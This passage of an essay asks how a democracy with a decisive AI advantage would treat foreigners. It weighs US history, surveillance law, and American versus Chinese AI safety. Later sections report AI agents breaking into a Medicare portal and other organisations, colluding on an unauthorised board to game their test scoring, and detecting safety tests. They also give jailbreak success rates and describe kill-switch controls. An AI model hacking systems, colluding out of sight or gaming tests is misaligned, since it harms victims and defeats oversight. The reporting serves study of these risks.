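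The United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert cases, and in at least six it tried to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. In about one in eight cases, it encouraged an autocracy to become a democracy. O'Rourke concludes that American leaders supported whichever type of government they thought would serve American interests. She also found that covert operations worked best against weak states, American allies and democracies, so being a democracy did not protect a country from them.

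However, the total of 64 is a poor measure of wrongdoing. Fourteen of the entries are efforts begun in 1949 against communist rule in China, the Soviet Union, its republics and its satellites. Helping Estonians resist the Soviet Union, which had annexed their country, is very different from overthrowing Guatemala's elected president in 1954.

The aftermath varied too. Absher, Grier and Grier found that democratic institutions declined sharply after five regime changes in Latin America sponsored by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Economist Writing Every Day's *Liberal Democratic Institutions Generally Improve After US Military Intervention (Post-Cold War)* summarises their study but reaches a more favourable conclusion about interventions since the Cold War.

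A dominant democracy can be compared with an autocracy on election interference. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) counts 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union, later Russia, deliberately took costly steps to help or hurt one side in another country's election. That is about one in every nine competitive national elections. The United States was responsible for 81 cases and Moscow for 36. Nearly two-thirds were secret, and on average the interventions added about three percentage points to the favoured side's vote. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) adds 37.4% more cases by rechecking the earlier years and extending the count to 2014.

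Officials have often defended this meddling by saying that the other side was doing it too. But Levin found only seven elections in which the two powers backed opposing sides. Many of the targets were also secure democracies. Forty-three of the interventions took place in countries with the highest possible democracy score.

These numbers misleadingly make the United States look worse than the Soviet Union, because Levin's data cover only interventions in competitive elections. Moscow didn't need to influence such elections in Poland or Hungary because it had helped to abolish them, which was a much greater wrong than secretly funding an Italian party.

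### Killing civilians in war

*Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) tested whether voters restrain governments from killing foreign civilians, using data on wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Democracies were more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants, and they did not seem to kill fewer in more recent wars.

An earlier article, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006), suggests why. Downes found that in wars since 1816, states targeted civilians when a long war with heavy losses made them desperate to win and to save their own soldiers, or when they wanted to annex land and remove the people living there. His main example of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, to which historians attribute roughly 400,000 to 760,000 civilian deaths. The American atomic bombs of 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end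 of that year. Elected leaders have a strong reason to save their own voters' lives, and in both wars they did so partly by killing foreign civilians, who couldn't vote for them.

The data are rough. Downes's dataset covers 100 wars and gives low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths, according to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009). *Victims of War*, Strachan's 2008 review of Downes's later book, notes that nobody knows the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million. Few states have killed 50,000 enemy civilians, so a handful of cases from the world wars probably account for much of the result. Other researchers have found no difference between types of government, and there is evidence that democracies abuse prisoners of war less severely.

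Counting only wars between states also leaves out colonial wars, which flatters democracies, and massacres by governments of their own people, which flatters autocracies.

Downes' explanation is mildly reassuring about AI, because a democracy with a decisive advantage and an army of robots wouldn't be desperate and would have few soldiers' lives to save. But this applies only if the democracy doesn't want its opponent's land.

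### The settlement after 1945

Defenders of American leadership can point to how the United States treated the countries it defeated. In Japan, American officials drafted a democratic constitution in about a week, women voted for the first time, and a land reform cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to about a tenth. The occupiers also censored newspapers that criticised them. The occupation ended in 1952, although the United States governed Okinawa until 1972.

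Between 1948 and 1952, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan, mostly as grants. It did so partly out of self-interest, because it wanted trading partners and feared that poverty would help communist parties. The Soviet Union also had reasons to want prosperous allies, but the economist Paul Marer estimated that it took about $14 billion out of eastern Europe in the decade after the war.

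The political scientist John Ikenberry gives the best-known explanation of this restraint in *After Victory* (2001). He argues that a state that has just won a great war can frighten weaker states into uniting against it. It may do better to join institutions that limit its freedom of action, so that weaker states accept its leadership. Democracies can do this more convincingly because foreigners can watch them make decisions and lobby them. Ikenberry's main evidence is the system of alliances and economic bodies, including NATO, that the United States built after 1945.

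The United States and the Soviet Union responded differently when allies wanted to leave. In 1966 President de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave the country, which they did. When Hungary's government announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Soviet alliance, Soviet troops overthrew it, and about 2,500 Hungarians died.

But France was a rich country with its own nuclear weapons, and the United States was much less tolerant of independence in Guatemala. In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry himself accepts that American power was more imperial in some regions than in others. His theory also assumes that the winning state's lead will fade. That state gives up some freedom now so that the rules will still protect it when it is weaker. If an AI advantage were as durable as Amodei hopes, the country holding it would lose that reason to limit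 itself.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the nearest precedent for a democracy with a decisive strategic advantage, and the United States did not use the bombs to conquer anyone.

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs under certain conditions. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium mines and every dangerous atomic plant, with no country able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were worked out, and it wouldn't give up its veto. The plan failed. Giving up the bombs would have been a remarkable concession, but the plan also required the Soviet Union to stop work on its own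 bomb and admit inspectors while the Americans still had theirs and would always know how to make more.

While only the United States had nuclear weapons, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of them. Some American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. President Truman rejected a preventive war.

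Moral objections were part of the reason the United States held back, but so was weakness. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in 1948, and at first it kept them unassembled. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people without making the Soviet Union surrender or stopping its army from overrunning western Europe. American soldiers and their families had also demanded that the troops come home quickly, and the armed forces shrank from 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years.

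American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is encouraging, but less so than it first appears. Truman could have killed millions of people and chose not to, but he couldn't have won easily, whereas a country with a decisive advantage in AI might. The bomb also didn't give the United States control of events, since Stalin tightened his hold on Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia during those four years.

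### Autocratic hegemons of the same period

No democracy has planned to kill or expel the peoples it dominated on the scale that Nazi Germany did. During the roughly four years that Germany dominated most of Europe, it murdered about six million Jews and shot or left to die some three million Soviet prisoners of war. Its planners expected to starve or expel tens of millions of Slavs to make room for German settlers.

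Indonesia allows a closer comparison, because an autocracy and two democracies held power over the same people within 25 years. Japan, then under military control, occupied the islands from 1942 to 1945 and forced millions of people to work. The economic historian Pierre van der Eng estimated that about 2.4 million people died in the famine on Java in 1944–45. The Netherlands, where all adults could vote, then spent four years trying to retake its colony, in a war that killed about 100,000 Indonesians.

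The United States helped to end that war. It suspended Marshall aid meant for the Dutch administration in Indonesia, members of Congress threatened to cut off more, and the Netherlands recognised Indonesian independence in December 1949. But in the 1950s the CIA armed rebels against President Sukarno in one of the failed operations on O'Rourke's list. In 1965–66, while the army and its allies were killing between half a million and a million suspected communists, an American embassy official gave the army lists of names. Indonesians therefore have good reason to distrust the Netherlands and the United States, as well as to think Japanese rule was the worst of the three.

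Divided Germany is an even closer match, since the two halves shared a language and history. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and far fewer went the other way.

The historian John Coatsworth argued in *The Cambridge History of the Cold War* (2010) that, between 1960 and 1990, Latin America had far more political prisoners, torture victims and executions of peaceful dissidents than the Soviet Union and its European satellites. That period excludes Stalin's much bloodier rule, and Latin American governments did most of the killing. But the United States armed many of those governments and had helped some of them take power.

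### Unequal comparisons

Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and Stalin's Soviet Union were among the worst governments in history, so they are poor examples of a typical autocracy. David Kang argues in *East Asia Before the West* (2010) that imperial China mostly kept peace with Korea, Vietnam and Japan for centuries while it dominated the region. But the Qing emperor's armies almost wiped out the Dzungars, a Central Asian people, in the 1750s. There have been so few dominant democracies and autocracies that adding one or two cases can change the comparison considerably.

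Stronger states have more chances to do harm. The United States is known to have interfered in more elections than the Soviet Union, partly because it had more money and wider reach, and partly because historians can read more of its secret files.

Standards have changed as well. Few governments in 1900 thought conquering a colony needed much excuse, so comparing Britain in 1877 with China today would be unfair to Britain. The most recent period of American dominance, after the Soviet collapse in 1991, is a better guide. The United States annexed no country, but in 2003 it invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval, because of weapons that turned out not to exist. Estimates of Iraqi deaths by 2011 range from about 120,000 civilians killed by violence to more than 400,000 deaths from all the war's effects. American troops left that year, after Iraq's elected leaders refused to grant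 them the legal immunity Washington wanted.

### Giving up power

Objections at home helped end British rule in Kenya, as they did French rule in Algeria. In March 1959 guards at Hola, a British detention camp in Kenya, beat eleven prisoners to death. The government first blamed the deaths on drinking water. Members of Parliament from both main parties exposed the lie and attacked the killings. Iain Macleod, who became colonial secretary that October, later said Hola had convinced him that Britain must move Kenya towards independence. Kenya became independent in 1963.

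By then Britain had been fighting an uprising in Kenya for years, and estimates of Kenyan deaths range from about 12,000 to 50,000 or more. Parliament's outrage helped push Britain to leave, but staying had also become harder, because Britain was poorer than before the Second World War and both superpowers were pressing it to give up its empire.

Autocracies have also given up control of foreign peoples. In 1989 the Soviet Union allowed the communist governments of eastern Europe to fall without sending in its army, whereas democratic France had left Algeria only after a war that killed at least a quarter of a million people. But the Soviet example partly supports defenders of democracy, because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had already loosened censorship and allowed contested elections.

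### Degree and kind

The record supports a difference of degree between democracies and autocracies. Foreigners generally fared much better under the dominant democracies of the 20th century than under Hitler, Stalin or imperial Japan, and the difference amounted to millions of lives. That difference was much smaller, and sometimes absent, where a democracy saw the people under its control as rebels or possible communists.

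The record doesn't support the stronger claim that democracies are a different kind of power that outsiders can trust not to commit atrocities. A democracy can even try to destroy a people. After California became a state in 1850, its elected legislature paid for militias that hunted Native Californians, almost none of whom could vote. Benjamin Madley estimates in *An American Genocide* (2016) that settlers and soldiers killed between 9,500 and 16,000 of them from 1846 to 1873. Disease, hunger and forced labour killed many more.

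Democracies also tended to treat foreign peoples best when they needed their support. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan as allies against the Soviet Union, so it had reason to make them prosperous and to listen to their governments. It had less reason to treat Guatemala this way because it needed much less from Guatemala. A democracy with a decisive advantage in AI might not need any other country, in which case it would lack this reason to treat foreigners well.

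## What a dominant democracy would owe to non-citizens

A democracy that no longer needed other countries could still have duties to them. Few people would deny that it should leave peaceful countries alone and make up for harm it does by mistake. People disagree more about whether non-citizens, such as Indonesians, should also be able to find out what such a state is doing with its AI, challenge what it does and make it stop.

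### Answering to voters and answering to the people affected

The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane define accountability in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) as a right to hold someone to standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they haven't. That judgment requires information, so anyone who says a state is accountable for its AI should be able to name the standards, the source of the information, the sanctions and the people who may invoke them.

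A ruler might answer to the people who delegated his power or to the people it affects, and Grant and Keohane point out that he can answer fully to one group and not at all to the other. If an American president disabled Indonesia's defences and was then re-elected, he would have answered to American voters but not to Indonesians.

Accountability in this sense also comes after the event. The prospect of punishment may deter a president, but if he does something irreversible, punishing him won't help the victims. A veto works beforehand, so it protects people in a way that even a very good court can't.

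The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti makes a more modest demand of states in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). He compares a modern state to the owner of a flat in a crowded tower block, whose decisions constantly affect the neighbours. He thinks states hold their power partly on behalf of humanity, so they should hear the foreigners whom a decision would affect, weigh their interests, and accommodate them when this requires little sacrifice. States may still favour their own citizens and make the final decision.

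An Indonesian would gain something from this duty, because officials who have to listen will sometimes learn of harm they could easily avoid. But Benvenisti offers little means of enforcing it, so a dominant state could hear her out, decide against her and face no consequences. Burke's idea of power as a trust had the same weakness.

### What foreigners got from surveillance law

Democracies already hold great power over foreigners' data, so one can check how much accountability they have accepted for it.

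In July 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. In the judgment, known as *Schrems II* after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, the court found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no rights they could enforce against it in court. An ombudsperson at the State Department handled complaints, but the judges doubted the office's independence and saw no sign that it could bind the intelligence agencies.

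President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. It requires American agencies to intercept communications only where this is necessary for a listed purpose and proportionate to it, and to consider people's privacy regardless of nationality. A president can add purposes to the list, in secret if national security requires it. The standard covers Indonesians, but they cannot complain that an agency has broken it, because only people from "qualifying states" can do so. A state qualifies if it protects Americans' data, allows commercial data to flow to the United States, and approving it would serve American interests. The attorney general has approved the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Britain and Switzerland.

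A European can complain about US surveillance without proving that anyone spied on him. An intelligence official investigates, and the complainant can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court. Its judges come from outside the government, a special advocate argues his side, and the court can order the agencies to delete his data. But the court gives every complainant the same answer, that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy. It doesn't tell him which, or whether the agencies had his messages.

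The court is also easy to undo. The attorney general created it by regulation, under an order that a president could revoke. He also appoints its judges, though he can dismiss them only for cause. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose job includes reviewing the complaints system every year. This left the board without a quorum. The EU's General Court nevertheless upheld the arrangement in September 2025, rejecting a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. It judged the arrangement by the facts of 2023, when the EU approved it. Latombe appealed to the higher court, which had struck down both earlier agreements.

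In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated the right to privacy of two foreigners living abroad. Joshua Wieder, an American in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian in Berlin, suspected that British intelligence had intercepted their messages. A British tribunal had refused to examine their complaints because they lived outside Britain. The European court reasoned that the interference with their privacy happened in Britain, where British agencies intercepted and searched the messages. Similarly, police who search a house in London interfere with the owner's privacy even if she is in Jakarta.

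This protection doesn't depend on nationality or on what the complainant's government can threaten, so an Indonesian could rely on it. If American courts accepted the same reasoning, an AI in Virginia that read Indonesians' messages would have to respect their privacy. But Wieder and Guarnieri didn't learn from the judgment whether Britain had read their messages, and the court allows mass interception if the safeguards are good enough. The reasoning is also harder to apply to a cyberattack on a computer in Jakarta than to a search in London. And Britain could leave the European Convention on Human Rights with six months' notice.

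### AI safeguards that stop at the border

Proposals for restraining AI also treat residents and foreigners differently. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only at home. He sees "no justification" for using them against Americans but thinks there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries, such as the Russian army in Ukraine. He also proposes limits on domestic mass surveillance but no equivalent limit on collecting foreigners' data.

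Some of his measures could help outsiders. An American court with an "off switch" for autonomous weapons could in principle stop a drone army abroad. The right to AI advice he proposes would cover any person or organisation facing government action, though he would base it on American laws that mostly protect people in the United States.

There are good reasons for a democracy to limit its own use of AI most strictly at home. A government that turns obedient AI weapons on its own people can end democracy, and then foreigners lose whatever protection they had from its voters and courts. Armies and spies also have legitimate work to do abroad. Few people think Ukraine should need a court order to read a Russian general's messages. And foreigners normally have their own governments to protect them, whereas Americans have no other government to protect them from their own.

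That last reason fails for a state with a decisive advantage, because no other government could protect its people from it. The example of Ukraine also justifies less than the line allows. A Russian soldier crossing the border is a threat, but an Indonesian nurse is no more dangerous than an American one. A fairer rule would depend on what people are doing. It would permit autonomous weapons against an invading army and spying on the officials who command it, but forbid mass surveillance of peaceful people anywhere. Executive Order 14086 already goes some way towards this, at least on paper.

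Amodei would require every member of his coalition to adopt safeguards like the American ones. These would protect people from their own government, but they would not protect Germans from the American government. He also wants members to share intelligence that AI collects. Without a further rule, Washington could give the German government information about Germans that the German government may not collect itself.

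### The Medicare breach

In 2026 the Australian government learned how little an outsider can do when it depends on an American company to tell it what has happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that the government gave to parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and settings, and left a small test file behind. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal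 file names.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 1 September Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but they didn't discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's reporting. On 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, OpenAI emailed a public inbox that the responsible agency checks once a day. Staff saw the message the following afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public learned of it five days later.

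OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or credentials. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among what the agent retrieved, but gives no source. Australia could check its own server logs, but it needed OpenAI to explain what the agent had been trying to do.

The Australian parliament had real but limited powers. A committee could hold hearings, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to come. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney instead and apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. A senator then got the government to release its messages.

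No penalty followed. The federal police told the committee they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. There was also no clear standard for OpenAI to have broken. The company says in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* that the industry has none for reporting when AI behaves in ways its makers didn't intend.

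Parliament can write such a standard into law. In November the government announced plans for a regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that ministers are considering making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by one's AI. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

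Publicity alone had some effect. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that by October OpenAI had promised to notify victims at once, even before it understood an incident, and that it told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. But the original incident was an accident, OpenAI wants Australian customers, and Australia is a rich ally of the United States. An intelligence agency that broke in deliberately would have no reason to notify its victims, and a poorer country that found out would have less leverage over the agency.

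### Duties ranked by the control they give

The table ranks possible duties from the one that gives outsiders least control to the one that gives them most.

| Duty | What it lets outsiders do | Who could enforce it against a state nobody can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances | Remind the state of its promise | Its own voters |
| Notice | Prepare, or protest | Its officials, journalists and whistleblowers |
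| Compensation | Recover some losses afterwards | Its legislature, which must find the money |
| Outside inspectors | Check the facts for themselves | Nobody, once the state expels them |
| Courts | Obtain an order to stop | Its officials and soldiers, if they obey judges |
| Votes | Influence decisions, and sometimes lose | Its own courts, unless outsiders also hold part of the system |
| Vetoes | Block a decision | Outsiders, if they can physically stop the AI |
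| Time limits on control | Recover their independence | Its own government, or hardware that stops working |

Time limits come last because a limit that took effect would end the state's control altogether. Outsiders gain nothing from a limit before it takes effect, so Indonesians would need the state to fulfill some of its other duties in the meantime.

Compensation and courts have both disappointed people harmed by the United States. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. A tribunal set up by agreement between the two countries later awarded more than $2 billion in damages, but the American fund for paying them was $150 million, and most of the awards remain unpaid. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States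 vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply and never paid Nicaragua compensation.

Powerful states sometimes keep commitments that nobody could force them to keep. In 2023 the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under international inspection. In 1977 it agreed to hand over the Panama Canal by the end of 1999, and it did, although Panama could never have taken the canal by force. A duty to outsiders can therefore have value even if they can't enforce it, because Americans can enforce it on their behalf. But such a commitment can also weaken. In January 2025 President Trump said that the United States was taking the canal back.

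Notice ranks low, but nearly everything above it depends on it. A Kenyan who doesn't know that an AI has read her messages can't sue, claim compensation or ask her government to use its veto. Amodei already wants companies to report serious safety incidents promptly, and extending that to the foreign governments affected would take little extra effort. But no state will give notice of its spying while the spying continues. Inspectors with access to the records could make up for some of that by reporting on abuses without publishing secrets.

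Under Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project, countries outside the project but "in good standing" would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country in the world qualified, Indonesia would get about 0.2% of the total equity. That could be a great deal of money, but only members would have influence over decisions. Even a member's vote would give it less influence than it seems to if one member could outvote all the others.

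The draft also lets the members judge whether they have kept their own promises. A two-thirds majority decides whether an outside country is in good standing, so the nine founders, who would together hold 67% of the equity, could strip Indonesia of its benefits without any other country's agreement. Enforcing the treaty takes the same majority, so the United States, with 52%, could block enforcement against itself.

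### Promising before winning

A democracy has more reason to accept limits before it wins than afterwards, because it still needs help. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to it, losing is worth 0, and it has a 50% chance of winning. Other countries offer chips and engineers that would raise the chance to 65%, in return for a share of power and benefits that would reduce the value of winning to 90. Accepting the offer is worth 0.65 × 90, or 58.5, compared with 50 for refusing it. Once the democracy has won, however, it gets 90 if it keeps its promise to share and 100 if it breaks it. The other countries can anticipate this and may refuse to help unless it has made the promise hard to break, so the democracy benefits from being able to bind itself.

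Including other countries would also be safer. Forethought warns that countries left out of a project that could govern the world might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack it. The United States accepted some limits on its power after 1945 for similar reasons, but a country that won an AI race might never need allies again.

So the form of the commitment matters more than its wording. A statute can give judges and officials something to uphold, and people used to obeying it may keep doing so, but a later Congress can repeal it. Engineers could also train the AI to refuse to attack peaceful countries. Forethought's draft would forbid making the AI loyal to any single country or person. Changing that rule would require the founders' agreement, so the United States couldn't legally change it alone, but it could still do so by force if it held the whole model and all the computers.

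The founders' kill switches address that danger. Half of the computing power would also be outside the United States, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. These measures would work even against an American government that no longer cared about its promises, but only until it could build new data centres and train another model in secret. The other founders would therefore also need to keep track of the chips. The draft's time limit is five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, and five years might be ample time to build a replacement.

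The founders hold all of these safeguards. To protect Indonesians equally, the project would have to give Indonesia, or a group of countries it trusts, a key or a kill switch too. If that worked, the democracies would no longer have a decisive strategic advantage over Indonesia, because Indonesia could stop them. A democracy that wants to be answerable to outsiders therefore has to share control while others can still refuse to cooperate, rather than plan to win complete control first and share it later.

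Supporters of democratic leadership will worry about the serious risk that a kill switch held by an outside country could disable the democracies' defences during a war, perhaps because China had bribed or threatened whoever held it. Requiring several countries to act together to use the switch would reduce this risk, as would a narrower lock that blocked only operations against the country holding it. If Indonesia held such a lock, for example, it would have to block attacks on Indonesia without blocking the defence of Australia, and nobody has yet built a lock that can do this reliably.

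## Comparing an American-led with a Chinese-led outcome

Neither the United States nor China has offered Indonesia a kill switch. Even if neither ever does, an Indonesian may want to know which country's lead would be worse for her. The answer could differ by danger, so it is best to ask separately about losing control of the AI, war, how the winner would treat its own people, how it would treat outsiders, and the chance of correcting mistakes later.

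### Safeguards against misuse

Many comparisons start with which government behaves better. A reply in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that the first question should be whether either country's laboratories could build a superintelligence that obeyed anyone. Nobody can test that yet, but testers can measure how well today's models resist misuse.

In September 2025, American government testers tried a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training, on models from both countries. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them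 from their task.

The American government has an interest in this result. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that "American AI dominates" and calls relying on foreign AI dangerous. But Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found something similar when it tested models from 15 developers in 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for their safeguards.

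The size of the gap depends on the test. In an earlier Cisco test, which a commenter cites in the forum discussion, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 100% of harmful requests, but Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%.

Newer Chinese models have uneven safeguards. In July 2026, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, and it never refused when testers had it build software exploits step by step. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks either. Anyone who downloads such models can remove their safeguards, so the openness that protects a Kenyan university from losing access also helps criminals.

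Chinese laboratories also publish less about their safety testing. Anthropic, their competitor, reports that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A Chinese state research institute, CAICT, has found serious risks in Chinese models, but according to the newsletter *ChinAI #351* it anonymises most of its results, so users can't tell which models to avoid.

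The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers company practices more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The existential safety column covers the companies' plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

| Company | Country | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | D+ |
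| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

The three highest-scoring companies are all American, at least in part, but being based in a democracy evidently doesn't make a company careful. The French company Mistral came last, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. The safety of an American lead would therefore depend on which American company was ahead.

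### Losing control

A model that refuses to help terrorists can still escape its makers' control, so jailbreak tests provide little evidence about that risk. The best evidence comes from 2026, and most of it concerns American laboratories.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, they were supposed to be working in isolation from one another. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

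Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't reflect either disclosure.

No similar break-in by a Chinese laboratory's agents seems to have come to light. This is weak evidence that Chinese laboratories have better control, because their models are less capable of such attacks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Chinese companies also disclose less, and a Chinese newspaper couldn't freely report an embarrassing accident. Still, publishing more safety tests didn't keep American agents under control in these incidents.

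Safety tests may mislead because some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports this about Chinese models, but Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score for detecting tests, nearly 80%.

### Whether the Party would act sooner

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies China's leaders, has given a good reason to think China might be safer. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the Chinese Communist Party would move early against an AI it couldn't control, because it wants above all to stay in power. It could place officials in companies and government agencies to watch for trouble. If he is right, people who think the Party is obsessed with power have more reason to trust it to stop a rogue AI.

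Chinese institutions have begun to take an interest in AI safety. In February 2025 China launched its own counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helps lead a state standards group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In September 2026 *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had identified loss of control as a risk. It has since reported that ByteDance has a new safety department and that Moonshot has limited the help its Kimi model gives with cyberattacks.

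But Chinese officials still seem to worry more about what AI tells people than about losing control of it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a Shanghai conference, found that regulators focused mainly on politically sensitive content and that laboratories treated safety largely as compliance. CAICT accepts that people might lose control of AI but gives the risk medium to low priority, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

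An AI with hidden aims could pass any test of political loyalty by giving the approved answers. Shih's argument therefore works only if the Party recognises the threat in time. The Party may also see AI as a solution to its oldest problem, the loyalty of its officials, since an AI could monitor them more closely than other officials can. A party that relied on AI to stay in power would have a strong reason not to switch it off.

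Engineers would also have to report bad news. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. A worried Chinese engineer could still tell the Party privately, but this would help only if someone senior wanted to know. An American engineer can go to a journalist, although that is also risky.

The American government can also act quickly. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. Shih has identified a real motive for Chinese caution, but there isn't yet enough evidence that China would be better at keeping control.

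### War

China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. Since then the United States has fought in Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and other places, including Iran in 2026. People who live far from both countries have had much more reason to fear being bombed by the United States than by China.

But China was too weak to fight far from home for most of that time, so its restraint is a poor guide to what it would do with a decisive advantage. It claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

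A war could also start before either country had won. The United States is ahead now, so if China overtook it, China's lead would probably be narrow for some time, and both governments might take desperate risks. The United States has a better chance of getting so far ahead that China gives up trying to catch it, but a large American lead might also provoke China to attack while it still could. If an American lead is less likely to cause war, that is mainly because the United States started ahead, and the same would be true if it were an autocracy.

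### The winner's own people

Americans would have much more to fear from a Chinese-style government than from their own. They can criticise their president, sue him and vote against his party, and no American policy today resembles the mass detention of Uyghurs.

China's censorship of AI mainly affects Chinese speakers. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

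The comparison is closer on how wealth would be shared. One commenter in the forum discussion expected China to share the wealth from AI more fairly, because American productivity gains have gone largely to the rich. Another replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on strategic industries, while American voters who lost their jobs to AI could elect a government that would pay them an income. Both are speculating about a future economy. Still, unemployed Americans could vote for a share of the wealth as long as elections worked, while people in China would have to hope that the Party feared unrest enough to provide one.

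### Outsiders

A government's treatment of its own people is a poor guide to how it will treat outsiders. American surveillance law gives Indonesians less protection than Americans, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot restricts Arabic speakers less than Chinese speakers. An Indonesian might reasonably dread living in China and still wonder whether Chinese power abroad would be worse for her than American power.

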